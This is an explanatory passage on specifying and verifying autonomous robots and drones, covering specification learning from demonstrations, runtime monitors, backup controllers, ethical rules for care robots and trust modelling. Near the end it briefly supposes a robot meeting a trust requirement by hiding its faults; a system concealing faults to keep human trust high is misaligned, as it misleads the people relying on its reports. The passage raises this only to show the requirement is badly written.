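For many tasks it is easier to show a robot what to do than to label logs. But a demonstrator may fail through bad luck, so one failure shouldn't rule out a specification. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) therefore models how likely the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator were trying to satisfy each candidate specification, then searches a large pool for the most probable candidate. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) made a method of this kind practical for longer demonstrations by reducing the computing time from exponential in their length to polynomial.

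Demonstrations that break the rules can be hard to get, because people won't demonstrate harmful behavior such as running into a patient. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) uses only demonstrations that follow the rules and assumes that the demonstrator is trying to keep some quantity low, such as the length of the route. A detour then suggests that some rule forbids the shorter route.

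The recording itself may also be wrong. Suppose the log of run A lost the entry that showed the robot slow at step 3. Run A would then look exactly like run B, and since one is good and the other bad, no formula could separate them. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, handle this as follows:

1. The engineer sets a limit, k, on how many entries in a run may be wrong.
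2. For each recorded run, the program lists every version that differs from it in at most k entries. With two signals, four steps and k = 1, there are nine versions, including the original.
3. The program looks for the smallest formula that fits at least one version of each run. It may leave a limited share of the runs unexplained.

The correct version of run A is now among the nine. But with so few runs, other corrections work just as well. If the program changes run A so that the robot is slow at step 1, the formula "slow" separates run A from run B. This formula is even shorter than ◇slow and just as useless, since it concerns only the first step.

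Fahim and colleagues tested their method on an air conditioner. The true rule was that whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioner is on at the next step. In three of four tests, with errors added to different parts of the data, the program learned this instead:

□(AC → occupied)

One learned formula requires the room to be occupied whenever the air conditioner is on. This is roughly the converse of the true rule. An air conditioner that never turns on satisfies the learned formula, so a controller built from it might leave people in the heat. The researchers consider their formulas closer to the true ones than those of earlier methods, but they call the results preliminary. In these four tests and six others, none of the learned formulas was equivalent to the true one.

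### Learning when a requirement applies

Mozumder and colleagues keep the written requirement and learn only the part that nobody can formalize, its precondition. For the rule about the vehicle in front, this is the set of images in which a vehicle is in the same lane within 10 meters. Their method has three phases:

1. **Labeling:** a program describes each training image with terms from a fixed glossary, such as "within 10 meters" or "in the same lane".
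2. **Training:** the engineers take an existing image generator and train it further on the images that meet the precondition.
3. **Testing:** the generator produces new images of the same kind. The engineers feed them to the driving network and check whether it accelerates.

Across 19 requirements about driving, handwritten digits and faces, separate classifiers labeled 91.9 percent of the generated images as meeting the precondition. The figure for driving alone was 82.3 percent, although some of the apparent mismatches were probably classifier errors.

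The tests exposed problems in the requirements as well as in the networks. One required the car to slow down if a red or yellow light controlled its lane, and the network failed it very often. The researchers found that the lights in the failing images were red but far down the road. The requirement was wrong because it ignored distance, which was hard to notice without examples. A developer might add a distance, such as "within 25 meters".

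In another case, the generator was at fault. The network was supposed to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 meters ahead. All 30 failures that the researchers examined showed a vehicle within that distance, so the requirement did not apply. The generator had not learned to judge 10 meters accurately, which is also hard for a person to do from a picture. After the researchers removed images with vehicles 16 to 25 meters ahead from the generator's training data, only one test in 1,000 failed. The learned precondition is therefore useful for finding faults, but not accurate enough to define "within 10 meters".

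### What examples leave out

A log records what a system did, which may not be what it should have done. Suppose the corridor robot passes doorways at full speed on a thousand runs and nobody steps out. Every run looks good, so a specification miner may learn a rule that allows full speed at doorways. The robot will then pass if engineers verify it against this rule.

Using existing software as its own specification is circular in the same way. Galois notes that with some old systems, any change is by definition a violation. The researchers at the 2025 seminar disagreed about whether code counts as a specification. A formula mined from existing software can still document it and reveal when a later version behaves differently, but it can't show that the original behavior was right. Labeling runs as good or bad avoids the circularity only because the person labeling them already knows something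 about the requirement.

Rare conditions may also be missing from the examples. Mozumder and colleagues found that their generated images varied in much the same way as the training images. This makes the tests realistic, but a generator trained on images without wheelchair users is unlikely to produce images that include them.

Even with plentiful data, engineers may not know which behavior a system has learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed this by training the same kind of network several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks scored almost equally well on ordinary test data but differed more on harder tests, such as photographs of eyes taken with a type of camera absent from the training data, so engineers could not use the ordinary test score to choose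 a network. This is the same problem as with ◇slow and the intended rule, except that nobody can read the rule a network has learned.

Later work found similar problems in individual systems. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite programs that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but relied on irrelevant features of the images. Such a program could agree with radiologists on the available data without having learned what they look for. Mozumder and colleagues tested a digit classifier against a written requirement. The classifier had 99.49 percent accuracy on ordinary test data but failed on more than a tenth of the generated images of very thick sevens.

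### Adding what people know

Most replies to these objections add human knowledge to the examples. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, designed ATLAS so that the user can also specify what kind of formula to look for. In their example, two processes share a resource and must not use it at the same time. From a recorded run, an ordinary miner may learn only that the first process starts at its first instruction. More runs may not help, because every run starts that way. The user can instead ask for a formula that begins with "always", contains no other temporal operators, and mentions the use of the resource as often as possible. ATLAS then finds the rule that the two processes never use the resource at the same time.

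However, the analyst had to know that the shared resource was what mattered. Zhang and colleagues say their tool is mainly for specification experts and people who build other tools on it.

Another option is a sketch, a formula with gaps where the engineer doesn't know what to write. For the corridor robot, the engineer might write □(near → ?) and let the program fill the gap from runs A to D. The shortest filling that fits is ○slow, which gives exactly the intended rule. The same four runs were not enough without the sketch. (Language models that translate written requirements into logic are a different aid, since they need the requirement in words first.)

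Engineers can also have people choose between the remaining formulas without showing them any logic. A program searches for a run that satisfies one candidate and violates another, and a person judges whether the run is acceptable. To separate the intended rule from ○near → ○○slow, the program could show a run in which a person first comes near at step 3 and the robot never slows down. A nurse who rejects this run eliminates that formula. Every answer rules out at least one candidate, so this uses people's time well. But the questions can cover only signals that the log contains. If the log records only whether someone is near, people's answers cannot show that the robot should give more room to a patient on crutches.

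## The case for checking and revising specifications while the system operates

Engineers stop recording at some point, but the robot keeps working and may first encounter a patient on crutches in its second year. Supporters of runtime checking argue that nobody can foresee every such event, so a program called a monitor should compare the system's behavior with the specification during use and react when they differ. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) makes this case for NASA's drones. The software that flies them is too complex to prove correct as a whole, but a monitor checks only the actual flight, so it needs no model of the software.

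A system's first specification may also become outdated if the system stays in use for years. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a mobility device that assists a disabled child. As the child's skills develop, the right kind and amount of help change, so a rule that suited the child at five may be wrong at eight.

### From a formula to a monitor

A runtime monitor reads the system's signals step by step and gives one of three verdicts on a formula: met, violated or not yet known. It reports "met" only if every possible continuation of the run would satisfy the formula, and "violated" only if none would. Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that later observations can never overturn either of these verdicts.

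For the corridor robot's rule □(near → ○slow), the monitor needs only three states:

| State | Meaning | What happens at the next reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing is due | Go to B if a person is near; otherwise stay in A |
| B | The robot must be slow now | Go to C if the robot isn't slow. If it is, stay in B if a person is near; otherwise go to A |
| C | The rule is violated | Stay in C |

A program can generate such a table from any LTL formula. It builds one machine that detects when the formula is certain to be true and another that detects when it is certain to be false, then runs them side by side. The resulting monitor can be very large. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes a standard construction whose monitors are doubly exponential in size, although those for short rules like this one stay small.

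Suppose the robot makes a delivery at step 3, and the monitor checks three formulas:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person near | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Robot slow | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| □(near → ○slow) | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Violated |
| ◇delivered | Not yet known | Not yet known | Met | Met | Met |
| □◇delivered | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |

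The verdict on □◇delivered will always be inconclusive. After any finite recording, however many deliveries it contains, the robot might still make deliveries forever, which would satisfy the formula, or never make another, which would violate it.

An engineer can make the rule checkable by adding a deadline. The formula □◇[0,3600] delivered requires a delivery within an hour of every moment, so the monitor can report a violation as soon as an hour passes without a delivery. It still can't report "met", because the robot could always miss a later deadline. The new rule is also stricter than the original, and somebody has to justify the one-hour limit.

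### Monitors on aircraft

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) is a tool that has worked with real flight data. It runs two checks for every formula about the future (Rozier and Schumann, 2017). The first gives a verdict as soon as the signals determine it. For example, if x must be true for two steps in a row but is true at step 0 and false at step 1, the check reports at step 1 that the rule failed both starting at step 0 and starting at step 1. The second check outputs "true", "false" or "maybe" at every step, so other software never has to wait for an answer.

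R2U2 can also diagnose the cause of a problem. Its designers identified five faults that could affect a magnetometer, a sensor that measures magnetic fields. They wrote six temporal formulas about the signals, and a Bayesian network uses the verdicts on these formulas to estimate which fault is most likely.

On NASA's Swift drone, R2U2 could read messages on the internal data connection but not send any, so it could detect a fault but couldn't command the drone to respond. The Swift was already certified for flight, and Schumann explains that a read-only design avoids the cost of certifying the flight software again. He and his colleagues demonstrated the tool on data from the Swift's flights.

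Another tool, Copilot, translates specifications into monitors written in C. According to Galois, one of Copilot's developers, the project began in 2008, and its early work included flight tests on a NASA drone to detect failures in pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. Goodloe, Scott and Perez (2024) admit in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* that in those years the team never claimed to flight safety officials that its monitors reduced any hazard.

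The team later rewrote most of Copilot. NASA engineers then asked whether it could protect drones from unsafe changes of flight mode and from coming too close to other aircraft. Such monitors count as critical flight software, so the developers added a program that proves the generated C code behaves as the specification requires. By January 2025, NASA's Langley Research Center was using Copilot to monitor drone test flights, according to the Copilot website.

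There is also evidence that a monitor could have prevented a real accident. In *Integrating Runtime Verification into a Sounding Rocket Control System*, Hertz, Luppen and Rozier (2021) ran the monitor R2U2 on recorded data from a rocket flight that ended in an accident, and concluded that it would have detected the fault and triggered a response in time. However, they already knew how the flight had ended, so the test is little evidence that a monitor would prevent accidents nobody has seen before.

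### A monitor needs a specification too

Dutle and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor's rules must come from outside it, and their own example shows how easily such a rule can go wrong. They describe a setting that keeps a drone at least 250 feet horizontally "and" 50 feet vertically from other aircraft, but the requirement they formalize uses "or" instead. A drone flying 300 feet directly above another aircraft violates the "and" version but satisfies the "or" version.

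The formula also requires the distance to be greater than 250 feet or greater than 50 feet, although the English says "at least". The difference is harmless here, but a monitor would enforce whichever version the engineer entered. The requirements tool, FRET, helps engineers catch such errors by accepting rules in restricted English and displaying a diagram of when each one applies. Copilot's interpreter lets them try out a specification before connecting it to the aircraft. Proving that the C code matches the specification can't detect a wrong "and", because the proof verifies the code but doesn't validate the specification.

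Monitoring can still be useful despite this objection, because a monitor's rule can be much simpler than a specification of the whole system. The separation rule needs only two distances, while a complete specification must also cover route planning and landing.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The drone software that Dutle and colleagues describe alerts an operator when a rule fails, but the alert is useful only if the operator has time to act. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, a monitor automatically switches control from the usual controller to a simple backup, as in the RSS car that brakes when its following gap becomes too small. Engineers have to prove that the monitor, the switch and the backup all work.

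The system must switch to the backup controller while that controller can still keep it safe. Suppose a hospital robot travels at 2 meters per second, brakes at 2 meters per second squared, and approaches a bed across the corridor. It needs 2² / (2 × 2), or 1 meter, to stop. If processing the scanner reading and switching controllers takes 0.3 seconds, the robot travels another 0.6 meters before it starts to brake. The monitor must react by the time the bed is 1.6 meters away. If it reacts at 1 meter, only 0.4 meters remain for braking, and the robot hits the bed at about 1.5 meters per second.

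A monitor for the requirement "never touch anything" would report a violation only when the robot hit the bed. To prevent the collision, it must check a stricter condition:

d ≥ v² / 2b + vτ

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the robot's speed, b its braking strength and τ the delay. At 1 meter per second, the required distance falls to 0.55 meters. It rises if the obstacle is approaching. A person walking toward the faster robot at 1.5 meters per second covers 1.95 meters in the 1.3 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the monitor must react at 3.55 meters. Reacting early enough to stop in time means the robot will often brake for people who were about to turn into a side room.

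Aircraft pose a further difficulty because most can't stop in midair. Ancel (2022) describes NASA software that predicts when a drone will break a limit, chooses from several prepared responses, changes the autopilot's mode if necessary and informs the remote pilot. Ancel (2024) reports more than 100 flight experiments on such systems. In the first set, the software only recorded the maneuvers it would have made, so engineers could examine its decisions before letting it control the aircraft. In later flights, the software carried out the maneuvers it chose.

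The same idea allowed the US Air Force and DARPA to give an AI system control of the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter jet. According to The Air Current, the jet's safety system monitors more than 200 limits. The safety system's core dates from the late 1990s, and engineers did not change it when they upgraded the aircraft to run machine learning models. They could therefore change the AI without redesigning the checks around it.

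### Monitoring the assumptions

Monitors can also check the environment assumptions. In Jackson's terms, a requirement R should follow from the assumptions E and the specification S. If engineers monitor all three, the combination of results suggests where to look for the mistake:

| Assumptions (E) | Specification (S) | Requirement (R) | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Violated | Violated | The robot's software or hardware |
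| Violated | Holds | Violated | The assumptions, or the choice of where the robot works |
| Hold | Holds | Violated | The list of assumptions, which is incomplete |

The corridor robot may hurt somebody who steps out of a doorway half a meter ahead of it, even though every listed assumption holds and the software obeys every rule. If that happens, the engineers know that the safety argument left something out.

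A monitor can also detect a failed assumption and give a warning before anyone is hurt. The warehouse robot's assumption that walls stay in place is written as a formula, so a monitor can check it by comparing each scan with the map. If a partition has moved, the robot's proof no longer applies, and the robot can stop and call for help.

A monitor can check an operational design domain only if sensors can measure the conditions that define it. For their self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derive these conditions from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object. They use a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can combine to cause the hazard, and list the conditions that affect each event. They then divide the conditions into numerical classes. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimeters per hour, and the densest fog reduces visibility to less than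 60 meters. During operation, the car compares its measurements with the domain's limits to detect when it has left the domain.

A program can adjust a specification's limits using simulated runs, but people need to check the results. For the same lighting, fog and sun conditions, one published rule puts the car outside its operating domain at any speed above 43.79 km/h, while another puts it inside above 56.64 km/h if there is little enough rain. At 60 km/h in dry weather, both rules apply and contradict each other.

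### What a monitor can't detect

A monitor that shares the robot's scanner also shares its mistakes, so it reports no violation when the scanner misses a person.

Comparing several signals can reveal some of these errors. Rozier lists five kinds of check that her group found useful in the field:

| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | An altimeter that works only up to a certain height should not be trusted above it |
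| Rate | If a sensor shows the aircraft falling faster than gravity allows, the sensor is wrong |
| Relationship | Three altimeters should agree, apart from noise |
| Control sequence | After a takeoff command, the engines should start before the aircraft climbs |
| Consistency | The flight computer and the autopilot should agree on the next waypoint |

These checks work best when sensors fail independently. If fog hides the same pedestrian from two cameras, their readings will agree and both will be wrong.

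Bollig uses small invented systems to show limits on what any monitor can detect and how quickly. In one, the visible signals are the same whether or not a hidden error has occurred, so no monitor can detect the error, however much it observes or computes. In another, every error eventually produces a visible signal, but this can take arbitrarily long. A monitor will therefore detect every error, but engineers cannot guarantee that it will do so within any given time.

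Worn brakes could cause both problems. They may look like good brakes until the robot has to stop suddenly, when a warning comes too late to help. Engineers can detect the wear sooner by adding a sensor for it or, as Koopman and colleagues suggested for cars, testing the brakes from time to time.

A monitor can report when it lacks the information to check a rule. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for monitors that receive only part of the information. One of these verdicts means that no further observation will show whether the rule holds. An engineer who gets this verdict knows that the robot needs another sensor, whereas "not yet known" might only mean that it is too early to tell.

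### Revising the specification

When a monitor finds a problem, engineers may decide to change the specification, and they then need to know what the change permits. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that comparing the text of two versions, as programmers do with code, is unlikely to be enough. Consider three versions of the slowing rule:

| Version | Formula | Behavior it permits |
|---|---|---|
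| Original | □(near → ○slow) | The robot slows at the step after a person is near |
| Small textual change | □(near → ◇slow) | The robot may slow long after passing the person |
| Large textual change | □(○¬slow → ¬near) | Exactly the same as the original |

To compare what two versions of a specification mean, a program searches for a run that one permits and the other forbids. For example, it might find a run in which a person is near at step 2 and the robot slows only at step 4. Satisfiability checkers, which determine whether any run can make a formula true, can do this search by combining one version with the negation of the other. If the new version forbids no run that the old one permits, a system verified against the old version also meets the new one. Otherwise, engineers may have to verify the system again.

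The comparison must also cover the definitions of words. If the hospital changes "near" from 3 meters to 4, the formula stays the same but the robot must slow down sooner.

Engineers may have to revise a specification before they know all the facts. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest partial models, which mark the parts that are still incomplete. Suppose a new ward is about to open and nobody knows whether its fire door will stay open. A partial model marks the route through the door as only possible. If the robot can reach the ward by another corridor, it can make a delivery whether or not the door is open. If the door is the only way in, the analysis shows that delivery depends on it, and the engineers know to ask the hospital whether it will stay open.

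A false alarm can also force a revision. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite an infusion pump, a device that delivers fluids to patients, whose verification reported an error because the specification lacked some information. The engineers removed the false alarm by adding the information, but this made the specification much more complex.

Some researchers want the system to adapt its goals by itself. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, includes this ability in his definition of autonomy. But he separates critical properties, which the system must never violate, from goals that it only has to meet as well as it can. This distinction is necessary because a robot that could raise its speed limit whenever it went too fast would never record a violation. RELAX makes a similar distinction by marking some requirements as invariants.

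It also matters how easily engineers can install a revised rule. In the drone project of Dutle and colleagues, adding a rule meant generating new monitors and reinstalling the software before the flight. They proposed including common monitors in advance and changing only the numbers in them. With R2U2's hardware version, engineers can load new formulas between missions without redesigning the circuit.

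### Certifying a system that changes

Under conventional standards, engineers complete the requirements first, then design, build and test the system before putting it into use. The certificate covers the version that passed. This process is poorly suited to a drone that learns new maneuvers from experience or a swarm whose behavior changes as the robots interact. Abeywickrama and colleagues examined several aviation standards and regulations, including DO-178C for airborne software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. None covered the kinds of learning systems that developers were then building for drones in uncertain environments. They called for standards that allow continuous certification during operation. Their review dates from the early 2020s and may not reflect current rules.

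With fixed monitors and backups, engineers can work within conventional standards by certifying the part that stays the same and letting the learning system change within set limits. NASA plans a similar division for Copilot. The generated monitors must meet the agency's Class C software criteria, while the program that generates them only has to meet the Class D criteria.

This arrangement makes sense for limits on speed, altitude and distance, where a simple program can detect danger and a backup can respond. It is less useful for the child's mobility device, because the requirement must change as the child grows. Somebody has to decide how much help is right at each age, check that the device provides it, and approve the new version while the child is still using the old one.

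## The case for writing human trust and social norms into the specification

A child's mobility device can stay within all its speed and distance limits and still fail the child. If it takes over whenever the child hesitates, the child may never learn to steer, or may refuse to get in. Some researchers argue that the specification should cover outcomes like these as well as collisions and late deliveries, because engineers can't check for failures it leaves out.

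### Being safe and being seen to be safe

When a person walks straight toward the corridor robot, it stops about 10 centimeters away from them. Nobody gets hurt, but a patient on crutches is unlikely to feel safe. Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that people will trust a robot to act safely only if it obviously does so, and that this may require a large safety margin.

An engineer can write a larger margin in ordinary temporal logic, for example by requiring the robot to slow down 4 meters away. But that number depends on what people in the corridor expect, not on the brakes and scanner. Expectations differ with background, so some people want an assertive robot and others a meek one.

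Other requirements are harder to express because a formula can refer only to signals in the model, and a robot's model often contains little besides positions and speeds. Suppose a robot uses exactly the same movements to lift two patients' arms to a shelf. It helps the first patient, who can't reach the shelf alone, but hinders the second, who is practicing the reach as therapy. No formula about positions and speeds can accept the first run and reject the second.

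When a robot and a person share control, the robot must also judge how far to trust the person. A rehabilitation robot has to keep someone upright while otherwise staying out of the way. To decide when to step in, it needs to estimate whether the person can do the task and what state they are in, such as how tired. But people may give a machine fewer commands as they come to trust it, so the robot could mistake a trusting patient for a weak one.

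Social failures need their own definition because they vary so much in seriousness. A robot standing too close to someone may not matter, but dropping a table it is carrying with a person may affect how the two work together for a long time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest a partial order, which ranks some pairs of failures and leaves others unranked. People may agree that dropping the table is worse than standing too close without agreeing whether interrupting a doctor is worse than delivering medicine late. A robot that can't avoid every failure could then choose the less serious one if the two are ranked.

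### Rules with exceptions

Engineers can write many social expectations as rules for particular situations. SLEEC rules, for example, cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), these rules define how a system responds to conditions it meets while running, rather than its overall goals.

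Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how a team of engineers, lawyers, ethicists and users can derive such rules. They start from a principle, such as respect for human autonomy, and choose something practical to stand in for it, such as asking for the person's assent. They match this to a capability, such as recognizing a spoken answer. Then they write a rule in this form:

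**when** trigger **and** condition **then** response **within** time limit **unless** exception **then** other response

The condition, time limit and exception are optional. The researchers' example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are:

| Name | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fire rule | When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes |
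| Fall rule | When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent; then do not call within 4 minutes |

Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a care robot that opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Earlier work read "unless" as "or", which allows two different formulas:

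open ∨ undressed ∨ distressed

(open ∨ undressed) ∧ (open ∨ distressed)

The symbol ∨ means "or". If the user is undressed but calm, keeping the curtains closed satisfies the first formula and violates the second. If the user is both undressed and distressed, neither formula requires the robot to open them. The paper avoids this by treating the exceptions as an ordered chain.

### How a checker finds a conflict

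The fire rule and the fall rule each look reasonable. But suppose a person falls and refuses help, and then the smoke alarm sounds:

| Alarm sounds after the fall | Call due by | Ban on calling ends | Can the robot obey both rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | No |
| 2.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 4 minutes | Yes, by calling after the ban ends |

In the first case, the robot's entire window for making the required call falls within the period when it must not call. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that looks for this pattern. It translates the rules into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for a sequence of events that blocks a required response. If the solver finds one, the program shows the sequence and highlights the clauses responsible. The method can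 miss conflicts that don't appear as a blocked response.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to 1 minute, which always leaves time to call if the alarm sounds after the fall. The rules can still conflict if the alarm sounds first. Suppose the robot delays its call, and the person falls and refuses help 1.5 minutes after the alarm. The ban then lasts until 2.5 minutes after the alarm, but the call is due by 2 minutes. A robot can avoid this conflict by calling as soon as it hears the alarm.

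A drawback of the shorter ban is that it lets the robot call after one minute even if a conscious person has refused. Adding an exception for smoke would remove the conflict and keep the four-minute ban. The checker can find the conflict, but people have to decide how much weight to give the refusal.

A second check is whether the rules stop the robot from doing its job. The fall rule forbids the robot from calling for help for an unconscious person, who needs it most but can't assent. The researchers limit the ban to people who respond, so the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting an answer.

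Engineers can then verify the robot's design against the rules. In one model of ALMI, the robot put off responding to a fall because it was fetching ingredients for a meal. The verification program found a run in which the robot called for help only after five minutes, one minute too late.

### What the case studies found

Feng, Townsend and colleagues applied their checker to nine systems, some of which existed only as designs and at least one of which was in use. A group that included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and engineers wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The checker then found 62 defects, about one for every four rules. The defects included conflicting rules, redundant rules, and sets of rules that ruled out desirable behavior or allowed harmful behavior.

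The count is uncertain because *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 defects for 233 rules written with an early version of the same tool, and doesn't explain the difference.

The checker also treats every term as a meaningless symbol. Suppose one rule makes a robot mute its notifications when its battery is low and another makes it send a warning. The robot can't do both at once, but the checker doesn't detect the conflict unless the specification states that muting blocks warnings. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to suggest such relations for the same nine systems. The model proposed 103, and a majority of the human reviewers accepted 53 of them. Adding those 53 exposed 13 more defects, including six rules that were impossible to obey whenever they applied.

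| System | Rules | Exceptions | Further defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI care robot | 39 | 8 | 0 |
| Forest-protection agent | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Car that gives way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| Patient health monitor | 29 | 4 | 2 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 39 | 0 |
| Industrial robot arm working with people | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Emergency-department triage robot | 26 | 20 | 9 |
| Checker of data-processing agreements | 26 | 4 | 0 |
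| Monitor of drivers' attention | 28 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 233 | 111 | 13 |

Careful people can miss these defects when they work unaided. In another trial, a lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia, and 34 defects remained after they checked the rules by hand.

This is good evidence that social rules written by experts contain contradictions and that a program can find many of them, but weaker evidence that the corrected rules are right. The people who wrote and judged the rules also co-authored the papers, although the teams kept them separate from the tool's developers. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules and exceptions is sufficient.

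Conflicts can also arise when users change their minds. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient switches to a more restrictive consent setting while a system is monitoring their vital signs outdoors. Continuing would violate the new consent setting, but stopping would defeat the monitoring goal, so the controller gets stuck. The checker detected this conflict before anyone built the system, but the designers still have to choose which goal takes priority.

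### Trust as a hidden quantity

SLEEC rules describe what a robot does, so they cover trust only indirectly. Another line of research puts trust itself into the model. Wang, Humphrey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop*, consider one person supervising several robots that must visit a set of places without hitting anything. No sensor measures trust, so their program treats the person's trust in each robot as a hidden quantity between 0 and 1 and estimates it. The expected trust at step t is

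T̄(t) = A T(t−1) + B₁P(t) − B₂P(t−1) + C₁H(t) − C₂H(t−1) + D₁F(t) − D₂F(t−1)

P is the robot's performance, H is the person's performance, and F is a zero or negative penalty for faults. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experimental data.

This example leaves out the person's performance and sets A to 0.9, B₁ and D₁ to 0.5, and B₂ and D₂ to 0.4. The robot's performance stays at 0.5, and trust starts at 0.6. With no fault, expected trust at the next step is 0.59. If the robot enters an obstacle region and F drops from 0 to −0.2, expected trust is 0.49. The program then corrects its estimate using the person's actions, such as taking over the route planning, and occasional reports of whether their trust has risen or fallen.

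The performance measure depends on the robot's share of all the obstacles detected and places reached by the team, so a faultless robot in an empty area scores badly.

The system assigns more destinations to robots that the person trusts more. When trust is high, it also offers the person manual control for risky shortcuts between obstacles. The specification is a temporal-logic formula that covers only destinations, obstacles and other robots, so trust affects how the system meets the specification but is not part of it.

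An engineer could go further and write a formula about trust. A simple one is

□(trust ≥ 0.7)

This is a bad requirement, because a robot could satisfy it by hiding its faults. A better one compares trust with the robot's measured success rate at the task:

□(|trust − reliability| ≤ 0.2)

But the robot can't guarantee this either, because trust belongs to the environment. Unless the engineer assumes something about how people respond to evidence, the specification is unrealizable. The robot can only guarantee its own actions, for example by giving a warning whenever estimated trust is too high:

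□(trust − reliability > 0.2 → ○warn)

The estimate may still be wrong, in which case the robot warns people who don't need it or fails to warn those who do.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) tested planning with a hidden trust state in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*. A person and a robot cleared a table together, and the robot could build trust with low-risk objects such as plastic bottles before reaching for a wine glass. Planning with trust improved the team's performance in a simulation with 201 people and a trial with 20 people and a real robot. But the results suggested that maximizing trust by itself may not improve performance, which is another reason to avoid the first formula.

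### The car in the market square

Social expectations can also conflict with safety. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest that the car in the crowded market square would be more likely to get across if it crept forward instead of waiting for a clear road.

A rough calculation shows how long waiting could take. Suppose the car needs a gap of τ seconds, and people step into the road independently at an average rate of λ per second. The average wait before a long enough gap begins is

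(e^(λτ) − 1)/λ − τ

For a gap of 6 seconds:

| People per second | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 seconds |
| 1 | 6.6 minutes |
| 2 | 23 hours |

Even in the last case, a gap eventually comes with probability 1. The car therefore satisfies ◇crossed almost surely, even though it blocks the square for most of a day. Adding a deadline doesn't help, because then no car that waits for a clear road can meet the specification.

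Creeping works because people see the car edging forward and let it through. At half a meter per second, with a 0.2-second delay before braking at 4 meters per second squared, the car can stop in about 13 centimeters. The risk is small but not zero, since someone might trip in front of it.

The engineer could make some limits absolute, such as a maximum speed of half a meter per second near people, and state the other requirements as probabilities, such as crossing within three minutes on 95 percent of attempts. But if an absolute limit keeps the car a meter from everyone, the car still won't move in a dense crowd. Somebody has to decide how close the car may get to a stranger to signal for room, and whether it may do so with a child or someone facing away.

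Researchers have turned some traffic rules into logic, but Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that many social norms have no written standard. They ask whether someone must collect these norms before engineers can specify them. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* notes that behavior people find obviously reasonable is very difficult to write as requirements. Collecting norms also wouldn't remove every conflict. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no single system can satisfy at once.

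### Explanation as a requirement

Pedestrians would find an autonomous car easier to accept if they knew what it was about to do. Abeywickrama and colleagues want engineers to specify explanations from the start and give them the same importance as other requirements. Existing guidance often calls for explanations without defining them. The researchers say engineers need to settle an explanation's purpose, audience, content, timing and means of delivery.

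They draw on a study of automated loan decisions, in which explanations had two uses. An applicant could learn the reason for a refusal and take corrective action, and the lender could show that it had followed the rules. A delivery robot that stops in a corridor might need four kinds of explanation:

| Audience | Purpose | Content | Timing and delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient nearby | To know that it is safe to pass | "I am waiting for you" | Spoken within 2 seconds |
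| A nurse | To decide whether to fetch the medicine | A bed is blocking the route | A message after 5 minutes |
| An engineer | To repair a fault | Scanner readings and monitor verdicts | A log at the end of the shift |
| An accident investigator | To find the cause | Sensor data, commands and software version | A protected recording, available afterward |

The investigator's explanation affects the design most, because nobody can recover data that the robot never recorded.

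A monitor can easily check the timing using the formula □(stopped → ◇[0,2] announced), which requires an announcement within two seconds of every stop. Engineers can also check that the stated reason matches the one in the log, but they need a study with patients to find out whether patients understand it.

### Specifying trustworthiness and letting trust follow

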